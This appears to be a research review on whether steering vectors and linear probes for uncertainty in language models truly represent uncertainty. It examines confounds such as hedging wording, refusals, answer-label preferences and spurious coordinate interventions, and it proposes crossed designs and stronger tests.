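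Whether a hedge is a confound also depends on who wrote it. A hedge that a researcher puts in the prompt can affect the activation without making the model less sure of its answer. But a hedge that the model is about to write may result from its uncertainty, so removing the hedging component can also remove evidence of that uncertainty.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, give a practical reason to keep the targets separate. They distinguished confidently stated wrong answers from responses that express doubt, then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged expressed doubt more often than confident errors. Verbal signals were best at identifying expressed doubt, while internal signals were more informative about confident errors that persisted however the question was rephrased. A direction for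 expressed doubt could therefore miss confident errors, which give readers no warning.

### A direction for expressed doubt

Ji and colleagues set out to find a direction for expressed doubt. They told each model to answer in one sentence and to hedge if it was uncertain. Llama 3.1 70B then scored several answers to each question for decisiveness, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with human ratings on a sample of 50. The direction is the difference between the mean activations, at the last token of the question, for the questions with the least and the most decisive answers. Every prompt had the same instruction, so the direction can't come from hedges that the researchers added to one set of questions.

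However, refusals count as more uncertain than hedges in the scoring. In the examples given to the judge, an answer beginning "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores 0.6 for decisiveness, while "I don't know" scores 0. The questions scored as most uncertain were therefore probably ones the model declined to answer, and the direction may represent an upcoming refusal more than a hedge.

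The next table gives the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy, the measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Consistent refusals, which have zero entropy, lower some of these correlations. Llama 3.1 8B refused every time on 31% of PopQA questions but only 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. The 70B model refused far fewer PopQA questions, and its correlation on that dataset was much higher. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that a model represents doubt and ignorance separately.

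Adding the direction at every token made answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. Ji and colleagues then steered only the answers they had flagged as likely hallucinations. They steered an answer more strongly the more its semantic entropy exceeded its expressed doubt. On NQ-Open, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2% of responses. Correct answers fell from 50.7% to 47.7%, and refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.6%. Steering thus mainly changed how the model presented answers it would have got wrong, and did not make it more accurate.

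Random vectors of similar size reduced confident errors to 35.2% on the same questions. On TriviaQA, their reduction was about three quarters as large as the extracted direction's, which means much of the benefit there did not depend on the specific direction.

### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

If a model's stated confidence only reflected its answer probabilities, it would not help predict the model's behaviour once those probabilities were known. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, using 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without the option to abstain, and the researchers recorded the calibrated probability of its chosen answer. In a separate run, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level verbal scale. The model then answered the questions again, this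 time with the option to abstain.

Stated confidence and answer probability each predicted abstention, even after controlling for the other. This held in all four models, and question difficulty did not explain it. The two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct less well than answer probability did.

This result suggests two internal signals, but one signal could also produce it. Suppose a single signal $s$ with variance 1 drives both measures, and each adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

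$$m_1 = s + n_1, \qquad m_2 = s + n_2, \qquad \text{corr}(m_1, m_2) = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

A noise variance of 1.86 gives a correlation of 0.35 between the two measures. The best linear estimate of $s$ is then $0.26\,(m_1 + m_2)$. So even if abstention depends on $s$ alone, adding either measure to the other will improve the prediction of abstention.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variance in answer probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding either measure to the activations barely improved the prediction of the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal representation. But an activation that contained two perpendicular directions, one for each measure, would give the same result.

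To test causation, they steered Gemma with the vector described earlier, which contrasts large and small margins between the best answer and abstaining. They built the vector only from trials with correct answers and balanced the option numbers between the two groups. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

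This shows that the vector affects abstention, but the margin already includes the probability of abstaining, so the vector may contain a tendency to abstain as well as a lack of confidence. A mediation analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between abstention and the real answers. But a model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when abstention has the highest probability, so the mediator is almost the same as the outcome and the figure is less informative than it looks. The intervention also doesn't show whether stated confidence has an effect of its own, because the vector came from output probabilities.

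*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a separate process. Gemma received a question with its own earlier answer and had to rate its confidence. Steering changed the rating when applied at the line break straight after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. It had no effect at the token just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word. Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating. The answers contained no hedges, so words of doubt can't explain the result. The rating seems to depend on an evaluation the model makes after reading its answer.

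### One set of features and three ways to express doubt

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* compares three forms of expressed doubt in Qwen3-4B. In one of the paper's 450 short reasoning problems, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The certain version rules out the red and white boxes, and the uncertain version rules out only the white box. The model then generates an answer about whether the pencil is in the blue box. Neither version contains a hedge, but the certain version has an extra negation.

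On problems whose answer was open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in ordinary sentences, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5.

The researchers searched for uncertainty features in transcoders, sparse networks that approximate the computation in parts of a model's layers. They ranked features by how much more active they were on uncertain problems and by how strongly they pushed the output towards "might" or "could". The table shows the effect of tripling the strength of the top 20 features on problems where the model had been overconfident.

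| Form of expression | Overconfident answers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The selection partly explains the first row, because the researchers had chosen features that promote those words. The second row is more informative because "I don't know" contains neither "might" nor "could", so the features must do more than promote a few modal verbs. The last row could mean that ratings use a different signal, but the boost may also have been too weak to change the rating, since the model already put 95% of its probability on 5.

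Suppressing the 20 features removed every expression of uncertainty from answers that had been correctly uncertain, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing. The researchers infer that the model sounds certain by default and that a small set of features overrides this. If they are right, uncertainty and certainty are not two ends of a symmetrical scale, and a contrast between the two sets could mix several mechanisms.

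Boosting these features also raised doubt more for improbable scenarios than for probable ones, possibly because the model was describing implausibility rather than expressing doubt. For example, when the model was asked whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, boosting the features changed its response from "it's certainly possible" to "an unusual and impractical scenario".

The features may therefore also represent implausibility, or they may express doubt mainly where the scenario already gives a reason for it. Either way, their effect depends on meaning as well as wording, so removing them as a hedging confound would also remove some sensitivity to the question's content.

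### Several directions for uncertainty

Even without words of doubt, different datasets can yield different uncertainty directions. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a linear probe on each of 16 datasets to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, and most probes performed close to chance on other datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on each of three sets of maths word problems also worked on the other two. Probes on instruction-tuned models transferred better than those on base models.

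Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several types of uncertainty. Noise could also make the directions look perpendicular. In the earlier noise example, two clean estimates of the same feature from 50 prompts per set would have a cosine of only about 0.02 with each other. A researcher can correct for this by extracting each direction separately from two halves of its data:

$$\rho = \frac{c_{12}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

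Here $c_{12}$ is the cosine between the directions for two datasets, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the cosines between the directions from the two halves of each dataset. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both 0.04 and $c_{12}$ is 0.03, the corrected cosine is 0.75. Without this check, low cosines between probes are weak evidence for distinct types of uncertainty. Other possible causes of the poor transfer include cues specific to one dataset and a threshold that doesn't suit another.

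Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make a stronger case for separating stated confidence from accuracy. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly, using prompts that never mention confidence. They trained another to predict stated confidence, using prompts that ask for a rating without an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% and 85% of the variance on new questions, respectively, so both captured a real signal. The cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

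Comparing ten directions for each property instead of one gave a similar result. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, and random sets averaged 79 degrees. But these directions also came from probe weights, which Haufe and colleagues showed can point in a different direction from the feature's pattern in the data. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means, the accuracy and confidence directions had a cosine as high as 0.26 with rating-only prompts, far above that of two random vectors. With prompts that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was as low as −0.63.

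They interpret the reversal as reasoning interfering with the representation of confidence. The labels alone could produce the same numbers. Suppose accuracy and confidence have fixed, perpendicular directions and vary equally strongly, and that the two labels have correlation $r$. Each difference of means then contains some of the other feature, and

$$\cos(v_{\text{accuracy}}, v_{\text{confidence}}) = \frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

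A correlation of 0.13 would give a cosine of 0.26, and a correlation of −0.35 would give one of −0.62. The cosine could therefore change sign just because the model became more confident on questions it got wrong. Computing each direction with the other label held fixed would show whether the representation itself had changed.

The steering vector in the same study has a different confound. To vary the stated confidence, the researchers added one of 11 notes to the prompt and compared high and low ratings of the same question. They took activations at the last token of the prompt, where two prompts with the same question differ only in the note. The vector must therefore include the wording of the notes, although the researchers say that their comparison controls for prompt framing. Some of that wording may be part of the target in a study of expressed confidence, but it would be a confound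 in a study of the model's own uncertainty.

### Two readings of the evidence

The model could represent answer uncertainty and expressed doubt separately, with the two correlating because people tend to hedge about things they don't know. Projecting out expressed doubt would then be nearly harmless. Alternatively, the model could have one representation of uncertainty that affects answer probabilities, hedges, refusals and ratings in different ways, in which case projecting out expressed doubt would remove much of the answer uncertainty too.

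The best evidence for separate representations is that steering at the token before the answer doesn't change the confidence rating, while steering just after the answer does. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that in a model of classical Chinese trained from scratch, the internal uncertainty signal grew stronger throughout training, but the model never learned to express uncertainty in words. This is weaker evidence, because a single representation could exist before the model learns to put it into words.

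Training experiments give some support to a single representation. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for stating well-calibrated confidence after its answer. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049 on a standard measure, while accuracy barely changed. The model's internal representations stayed similar, and the activations where it stated its confidence became more clearly ordered from low to high. This suggests that training mostly improved how the model expressed a signal it already had. Training the model to write a special marker while reasoning changed its later layers more, so some kinds of output may need more new internal mechanisms than others.

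The transfer from "might" to "I don't know" in Qwen3-4B also supports a shared representation, but only for two forms of expressed doubt. In the study of delegation in Llama-3.3-70B, directions extracted from answer scores also affected stated confidence and delegation, which connects expressed doubt to the answer itself. These results fit partial overlap better than full overlap or none. Hedging and abstaining seem to share features, and answer uncertainty contributes to both without fully determining them.

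The prompt can also cause abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false reasoning questions. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead had a similar effect. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

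When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models answered about 66% of the abandoned questions correctly, whereas their accuracy on all the questions had been about 79%. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for only about a third of the abandoned questions. Abstention therefore reflected some real uncertainty, even though the extra option had triggered it.

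### A test that crosses hedging with answer uncertainty

A direct test would vary hedging and answer uncertainty separately. The researcher would sample several answers to each of many questions, sort the questions by how much their answers agree, and put each question in both a plain and a hedged prompt.

| | Answers agree | Answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | I have asked this before. What is the capital of France? | I have asked this before. What is the 29th largest city in England? |
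| Hedged | I may have asked this before. What is the capital of France? | I may have asked this before. What is the 29th largest city in England? |

Hedges can slightly change a model's answer probabilities, so the researcher has to remeasure the spread of answers in all four cells and keep only questions where the hedge leaves that spread about the same. The crossed-design formula then gives one direction for hedging, $v_H$, and another for answer uncertainty, $v_U$. The expected results differ depending on whether hedging is a confound or part of uncertainty.

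| Measurement | Separate representations | One representation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between $v_H$ and $v_U$, corrected for noise | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Scores along $v_U$ when answers agree | Same for plain and hedged prompts | Higher for hedged prompts |
| Effect of adding $v_H$ to plain prompts | More hedges, same spread of answers | More hedges and a wider spread |

A cosine near 0 would be ambiguous if the model treated the hedge as irrelevant to the question. The researcher should therefore test several hedges and use those that make the model's own answers sound more doubtful. If every such hedge also widened the spread of answers, that would itself suggest that hedging and uncertainty share one representation. A cosine of 0.5 would fit partial overlap, and projecting out hedging would then reduce a clean uncertainty direction's component along uncertainty by a quarter.

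## Do steering and transfer show what a direction represents?

After deciding what counts as a confound, a researcher still has to show that the extracted direction represents the target. Researchers usually offer two kinds of evidence: adding the direction changes the model's behaviour, and the direction works on new data.

The argument for accepting steering and transfer as evidence is that a mere correlate should fail both tests. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, if a direction merely correlated with uncertainty, adding it to a model's activations should not make the model abstain. If the correlation were an accident of one dataset, the direction should also stop predicting uncertainty in another.

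An intervention gives the strongest evidence of what a direction represents when its result is precise and unlikely. Techno-Science's *Researchers probe an AI’s brain and manipulate its response* describes an experiment with the sum −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. Researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal representation of 3 with that of 8, and the model output −34, the correct answer with 8 in place of 3. Across 31 kinds of edit, the answers changed as predicted in 90.3% of cases on average. A vector that only promoted one answer could not produce these results. Steering towards uncertainty rarely allows such precise predictions. The model usually just outputs "I don't know" or "HIGH" more often, and many components of a vector could cause that.

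### An unanswerability direction

One direction related to uncertainty has passed both tests. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) looked for a direction that shows whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They used four datasets and two open models, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage was insufficient.

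They computed a difference of means at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the prompt and the reply, which gave many candidate directions. They then added each candidate to the activations on $K$ separate validation questions and scored it by

$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model's next token is "un", the first piece of "unanswerable". The procedure keeps the candidate with the highest score, so it favours whichever vector most strongly promotes that one word.

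The table shows how well the directions classified questions for Llama 3 8B. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over both classes. The last three columns average over directions or classifiers from the other three datasets.

| Test dataset | Direction from the same dataset | Direction from elsewhere | The same, new threshold | Classifier from elsewhere |
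|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.7 | 70.9 | 81.9 | 60.1 |
| RepLiQA | 96.4 | 82.6 | 91.5 | 70.7 |
| Natural Questions | 78.6 | 69.6 | 77.4 | 67.8 |
| MuSiQue | 77.1 | 52.7 | 76.5 | 65.0 |

When Lavi and colleagues refitted the threshold on each test dataset, directions from other datasets did almost as well as the dataset's own. The ranking of the scores therefore transferred well, even where the original threshold did not. The comparison with the classifier is less clear, because they refitted the threshold only for the direction. With the original thresholds, the classifier did better on MuSiQue.

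Steering also changed how often the models abstained. At the highest strength, they abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, compared with 19.4% when the sign was reversed. But the strongest positive steering also made them abstain on 95.2% of answerable questions. A direction that made every passage seem insufficient would have this effect, as would one that promoted the word "unanswerable".

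The classification results are evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation. On RepLiQA, the direction flagged 96.1% of the unanswerable questions, but Llama abstained on only 41.9% of them, so the direction detected many questions that Llama went on to answer. The direction could still be measuring the probability of "unanswerable", if that probability was higher on these questions but too low to determine the reply.

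### What transfer can rule out

The additive model shows which confounds survive a move to new data. Suppose a direction comes from one dataset, where the target differs by $\Delta u$ and a confound by $\Delta c$ between the two sets of prompts. In a new dataset the differences are $\Delta u'$ and $\Delta c'$. If the feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the average scores of the two new sets differ by

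$$v \cdot (\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}) = \Delta u\,\Delta u' + \Delta c\,\Delta c'$$

The confound affects the gap unless it is balanced in at least one of the datasets. If hedges differ by 1.6 in both, as in the earlier worked example, they contribute 2.56 to the gap, against 1 for uncertainty. The direction then transfers very well, mostly because of hedges. If the new dataset reverses the imbalance, so that the certain prompts contain the hedges, the gap becomes 1 − 2.56 = −1.56 and the direction does worse than chance. A reversed dataset is therefore a much harder test than one that only changes the topic.

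Lavi and colleagues' datasets share some possible confounds. In the versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue that they used, the unanswerable items pair a question with a similar passage that doesn't answer it. One example pairs a question about when the NBA added the three-point line with a passage about an indoor soccer league. A direction that represents any mismatch between question and passage would work on both datasets. SQuAD is a better check, because its unanswerable questions look plausible for their passages. The direction from Natural Questions scored 81.7 on SQuAD with a new threshold, so a crude topic mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole result.

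All four datasets also share the instruction to reply "unanswerable", so transfer between them can't show whether the direction represents a missing answer or preparation to write that word. The same problem affected the economic-uncertainty direction, which transferred between datasets that both used the labels HIGH and LOW.

The direction could instead track plausibility. Questions without answers often sound odd, and Braun and colleagues' "uncertain" kitten was also implausibly heavy. Lavi and colleagues provide some evidence on this by testing their directions on two more datasets. SelfAware includes questions with no settled answer because they are subjective, philosophical or beyond current science, and CREPE contains questions with false presuppositions. With new thresholds, the F1 scores were 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE.

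A direction for implausibility should score well on questions with false presuppositions, so the low scores on CREPE count against this explanation. They don't rule it out, because CREPE's questions come from online forums, where the people asking may have believed the presuppositions, and the model may also have represented them as plausible. The higher scores on SelfAware are also ambiguous, because its answerable questions come from existing quiz datasets and so differ in style from the philosophical or hypothetical unanswerable ones.

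A crossed design like the one suggested for the kitten would separate unanswerability from implausibility. A passage that omits an animal's weight should score higher than one that states an absurd weight on a direction for unanswerability, and lower on a direction for implausibility.

### Steering towards an answer label

As Braun recounts, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Its reliability depended heavily on the behaviour and dataset, and changes to the prompt could prevent a vector from generalising. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* cites the same work as evidence that steering can depend on spurious features. A steering vector could therefore improve the average result while failing on some inputs or relying on spurious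 features.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (August 2026) shows how a steering vector can become a preference for one answer label. Its main test used Llama 3.2 1B on simple logical relations. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" almost every time, getting nearly all of the 11,427 entailment items right and all 4,957 contradiction items wrong.

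The study's vector is the average activation on successes minus the average on failures, so it contains almost the full difference between the two answer classes. Balancing the classes would remove that difference, but this model had no successes on contradiction items to balance with.

The vector still appeared to repair the model completely, raising accuracy from zero to 100% when the researchers added it only on contradiction items. To check whether it had repaired the reasoning, they ran what they call a cross-rule transfer test, which applies the vector to rules the model already handles well. A real repair should not change those answers. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the steered model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

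Further tests suggest that the vector acts on the answer label. It had its full effect when added only at the final answer token and no effect when added only during the preceding reasoning. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the random-direction control did not detect the label override.

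Even transfer to another model did not expose the problem. The researchers fitted a linear map between the activations of Llama and Qwen 3.5 9B and used it to transfer the vector, which raised accuracy on the target task from 6.2% to 96.6%. Both models presumably have directions that promote the same answer words, so a label vector can transfer as readily as a reasoning vector.

By its formula, the study's vector points from contradiction items towards entailment items, yet adding it made Llama answer "contradiction". This complicates the study's explanation, because the class imbalance alone doesn't account for the reversal.

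The text and the results table also conflict on steering strength. According to the text, no strength fixes the contradiction items without damaging the entailment items. But the table shows perfect accuracy on the mixed dataset at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68% at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table is right, the model's activations already separated the two kinds of item, and weaker steering corrected a badly placed threshold. Part of the collapse would then come from steering too strongly.

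The cross-rule test suits claims of repair, but it needs adapting for claims about uncertainty. Adding a true uncertainty direction should make a model doubt answers it would otherwise give confidently, so we should expect it to lose some correct answers. The 95.2% abstention rate on answerable questions therefore doesn't prove a label override. A better test keeps the meaning of the answers fixed and changes the words or symbols that express them.

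### The option's letter or its meaning

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* runs this test. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. The researchers used prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected to extract vectors from one label to another, such as from taboo to expected. They then kept the vectors fixed, reassigned the letters and measured which answers became more likely.

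Suppose A now means "expected" and C means "normal". A vector for the meaning "expected" should favour A, while a vector for the letter should still favour C. The table gives the average change in the log-likelihood gap between the two answers, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The letter column measures this change using the letter assignments from extraction, and the meaning column uses the new assignments.

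| Meaning of A, B, C | Change by letter | Change by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as extracted) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The two explanations make the same prediction with the original letters, so a study that tested only those would report a large effect on social judgement. After the letters were reassigned, most of the effect stayed with the letters and little with the meanings.

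The figures allow a rough estimate of each share. Suppose letter and meaning have separate effects $L$ and $M$ that add, and that the answer not involved in a vector always moves halfway between the other two. Averaged over the vectors, a pure letter effect then adds nothing to the meaning column when two labels swap letters, and $-L/2$ when all three labels move. The same holds for $M$ in the letter column. Over the five reassignments, this gives

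$$L - 0.2M = 3.39, \qquad M - 0.2L = 0.29$$

The solution is $L \approx 3.6$ and $M \approx 1.0$. Their sum of 4.6 is close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters, which suggests the assumptions are reasonable. Meaning accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect.

In this table, A is always the first option, so an apparent effect of the letter could be an effect of position. The researchers varied the order of the options independently of their letters, and also replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In all four models, the effect followed the symbol's place in its sequence (third for C, Z or 3) more than its row on the page. It also followed the symbol more than the option's meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but the reverse was true in Qwen.

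Nearly all of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector. The researchers used gradients to find the directions that most directly raise one letter's logit above another's. The component along those directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector kept 1.0%. A vector can therefore have most of its length in one component and most of its effect in another, so a high cosine with the target doesn't show that the target causes the change in behaviour.

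The letter effect also depended on the position and layer the activations came from. It fell by 98% when the researchers extracted the vectors at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options. It was weaker in earlier layers. Halfway through the models, steering followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, but from about five eighths of the way through, it followed the letter more.

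Steering followed the meaning under all five reassignments on another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good. The researchers take this as evidence that the answer varies between tasks. But they steered in the middle layers on that dataset and about three quarters of the way through the models on NormBank, so the difference could come from depth as well as from the task.

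Asking for free text removes the option letters. In tests of published steering vectors for Llama 2 on multiple-choice and free-text questions, the refusal vector had a large effect on the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusal in free-text answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made free-text answers more sycophantic. Success in one format is therefore poor evidence that a vector will work in the other.

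Having models answer in free text doesn't remove every confound either. The direction for large quantities changed models' choices more than a risk instruction did, and it did so without option letters. A vector can therefore produce output with the right meaning while representing something else that causes that output.

### Effects that pass through unrelated directions

Some interventions copy the value of a single learned coordinate from one run of the model into another, instead of adding the same vector to every prompt. Marks and Tegmark's swap of Toronto for Chicago also copied between runs, but it replaced the whole activation. If changing the coordinate changes the output as a hypothesis predicts, researchers often conclude that the model uses the feature in question.

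Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this can happen with a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the coordinate is $r \cdot h$, and changing it by 1 moves the activation by $q$, where $r \cdot q = 1$. Inserting the coordinate from a source run into a base run gives

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,q$$

In a toy model, one axis separates sentences about a man (−1) from sentences about a woman (1), and a perpendicular axis makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are $(-1, -2)$ and $(1, -2)$. A learned coordinate is read with $r = (1, 0.1)$ and written along $q = (0, 10)$. Replacing the man's coordinate with the woman's changes the activation for his sentence to $(-1, 18)$, and the model predicts a plural verb. This happens because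 the coordinate detects gender along the first axis but moves the activation along the second, though it could be mistaken for evidence that the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

Sutter and colleagues produced this false connection in Pythia-1B, a small open model. A rotation, which requires $r$ and $q$ to be the same unit vector, had weaker effects. In the example, a rotation that weights both axes equally would move the activation only to $(0, -1)$, and the verb would stay singular. A slightly more flexible linear map can move the activation far enough to change the output.

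The gender example is deliberately absurd, but researchers had considered it plausible that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether the units digits produce a carry. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to find this carry value in Llama 3.1 8B. Inserting the value from a sum without a carry should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and the map was effective at making such changes at its best layer.

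Removing the two-dimensional space that the map used lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at 99.1%. Addition in the model therefore doesn't seem to depend on that space. This isn't conclusive, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

Makelov and colleagues (2024) had already described a similar illusion, which arises from combining a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can also overlap with directions that have no later effect, so the overlap alone doesn't make an intervention spurious. In *Parasite Features*, the model can normally use both directions, but for unrelated purposes.

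Sutter and colleagues demonstrate the problem for learned coordinates and only speculate that probes and ordinary steering might have a similar one. Steering with a difference of means adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt, so it can't connect two directions in this way. But the vector can still contain two components with separate roles. Suppose $v = a + b$, where $a$ separates uncertain prompts from certain ones but has no effect on abstention, and $b$ makes the model more likely to answer "I don't know" but varies little between new prompts. The vector then classifies new prompts through $a$ and steers through $b$, so it passes both tests even though neither component would pass both on its own.

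### How low a bar random directions set

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ran a random-direction control on 29 base models and 17 concepts. For each concept, Henry computed the difference of means between two groups of matched sentences, projected it out of the activations at a late layer, and measured how far apart the groups remained at the final layer.

Removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In all 472 combinations of model and concept, removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions did. The size of the reduction therefore depends on which direction is removed.

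But the 0.07% for a random direction is expected from geometry alone. As in the risk-taking study, a random direction contains on average $1/d$ of a vector's squared length, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The models' activations have between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, which gives shares of about 0.2% to 0.02%, a range that includes the 0.07%. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio of the concept's effect to the random effect, even if the concept's effect stays the same. Henry therefore doesn't treat the ratio, whose median is about 2,550, as a measure of how specific the direction is.

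Almost any systematic component exceeds this baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a wording direction with a cosine of only 0.1 to the extracted vector has a squared overlap of 1%, about 41 times the average for a random direction. In the earlier example, removing the hedge direction alone would eliminate 65% of the squared distance between the uncertain and certain averages. A researcher who mistook that direction for uncertainty could report a result like Henry's.

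Henry measured separation rather than behaviour. Random vectors can be harder to beat on behaviour, because large ones may disturb a model enough to change its answers, as they did in Ji and colleagues' test on TriviaQA. Beating random vectors is therefore only weak evidence that a direction represents what it is named after, though failing to beat them is strong evidence against it.

A more closely matched comparison can change the conclusion. Henry first found that, in 69.2% of cases, removing concept directions from layers where they had stopped rotating worked better than removing them from the layer of greatest separation. But the layers where rotation had stopped were also deeper in the model. Removal from these layers beat removal from control layers at a similar depth in only 53.3% of cases, which is no better than chance. Random directions could not have revealed that depth was the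 confound, because both sides of the original comparison used real concept directions.

### Directions that read and directions that steer

The vector that works for detecting a concept is sometimes different from the one that works for steering. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four values, including social justice and duties to future generations, in discussions of climate change. They trained probes to recognise questions that involve each value. They also computed steering vectors by comparing prompts that gave the model a persona committed to the value with neutral prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was only 0.01 to 0.09.

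Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it. But the two kinds of direction come from different contrasts. A question can raise an issue of social justice without inviting an answer that argues for social justice, so the model may represent the topic and the argument as separate features. Haufe and colleagues showed that probe weights can also differ from the direction of the feature they detect. A fairer comparison would extract both directions from the same prompts.

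The text also calls the probe directions causally inert, but the results for Llama 3.2 3B suggest otherwise. A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers and picked the one that put more emphasis on a given value. The net effect is

$$\text{net effect} = P(\text{steered wins on the target}) - \text{average } P(\text{steered wins on the others})$$

Successful steering doesn't single out one direction as the model's representation. The probe directions and the persona vectors were nearly perpendicular but steered about equally well, with net effects of 5.8 and 5.9 percentage points. Neither set steered strongly. Braun also found that vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

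The net effect is a useful test because it counts unintended changes. The persona vectors overlapped heavily, with cosines of about 0.70 to 0.85, so steering towards one value also added much of the others. Cancelling this spillover, using the known overlaps between the four vectors, raised their net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Researchers studying uncertainty could use the same measure to check whether their vector also makes answers longer, more negative or more likely to be refusals.

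### Ranking the tests

The table ranks the tests from weakest to strongest by the confounds they exclude.

| Test | What it excludes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Chance and general disturbance | Every systematic difference between the two sets |
| New prompts from the same dataset | Accidents of particular prompts | Wording, format and topic that recur in the dataset |
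| Prompts from another dataset | Confounds that the datasets don't share | Shared instructions, answer labels and correlated meanings |
| Steering in the original answer format | Properties that don't affect the output | Answer labels and other causes of the same output |
| Steering with reassigned labels or in free text | Preferences for a particular letter or label | Other features that lead to the same behaviour |
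| Reading and steering with a confound balanced or reversed | That confound, if its effect simply adds to the target's | Confounds that nobody has named |

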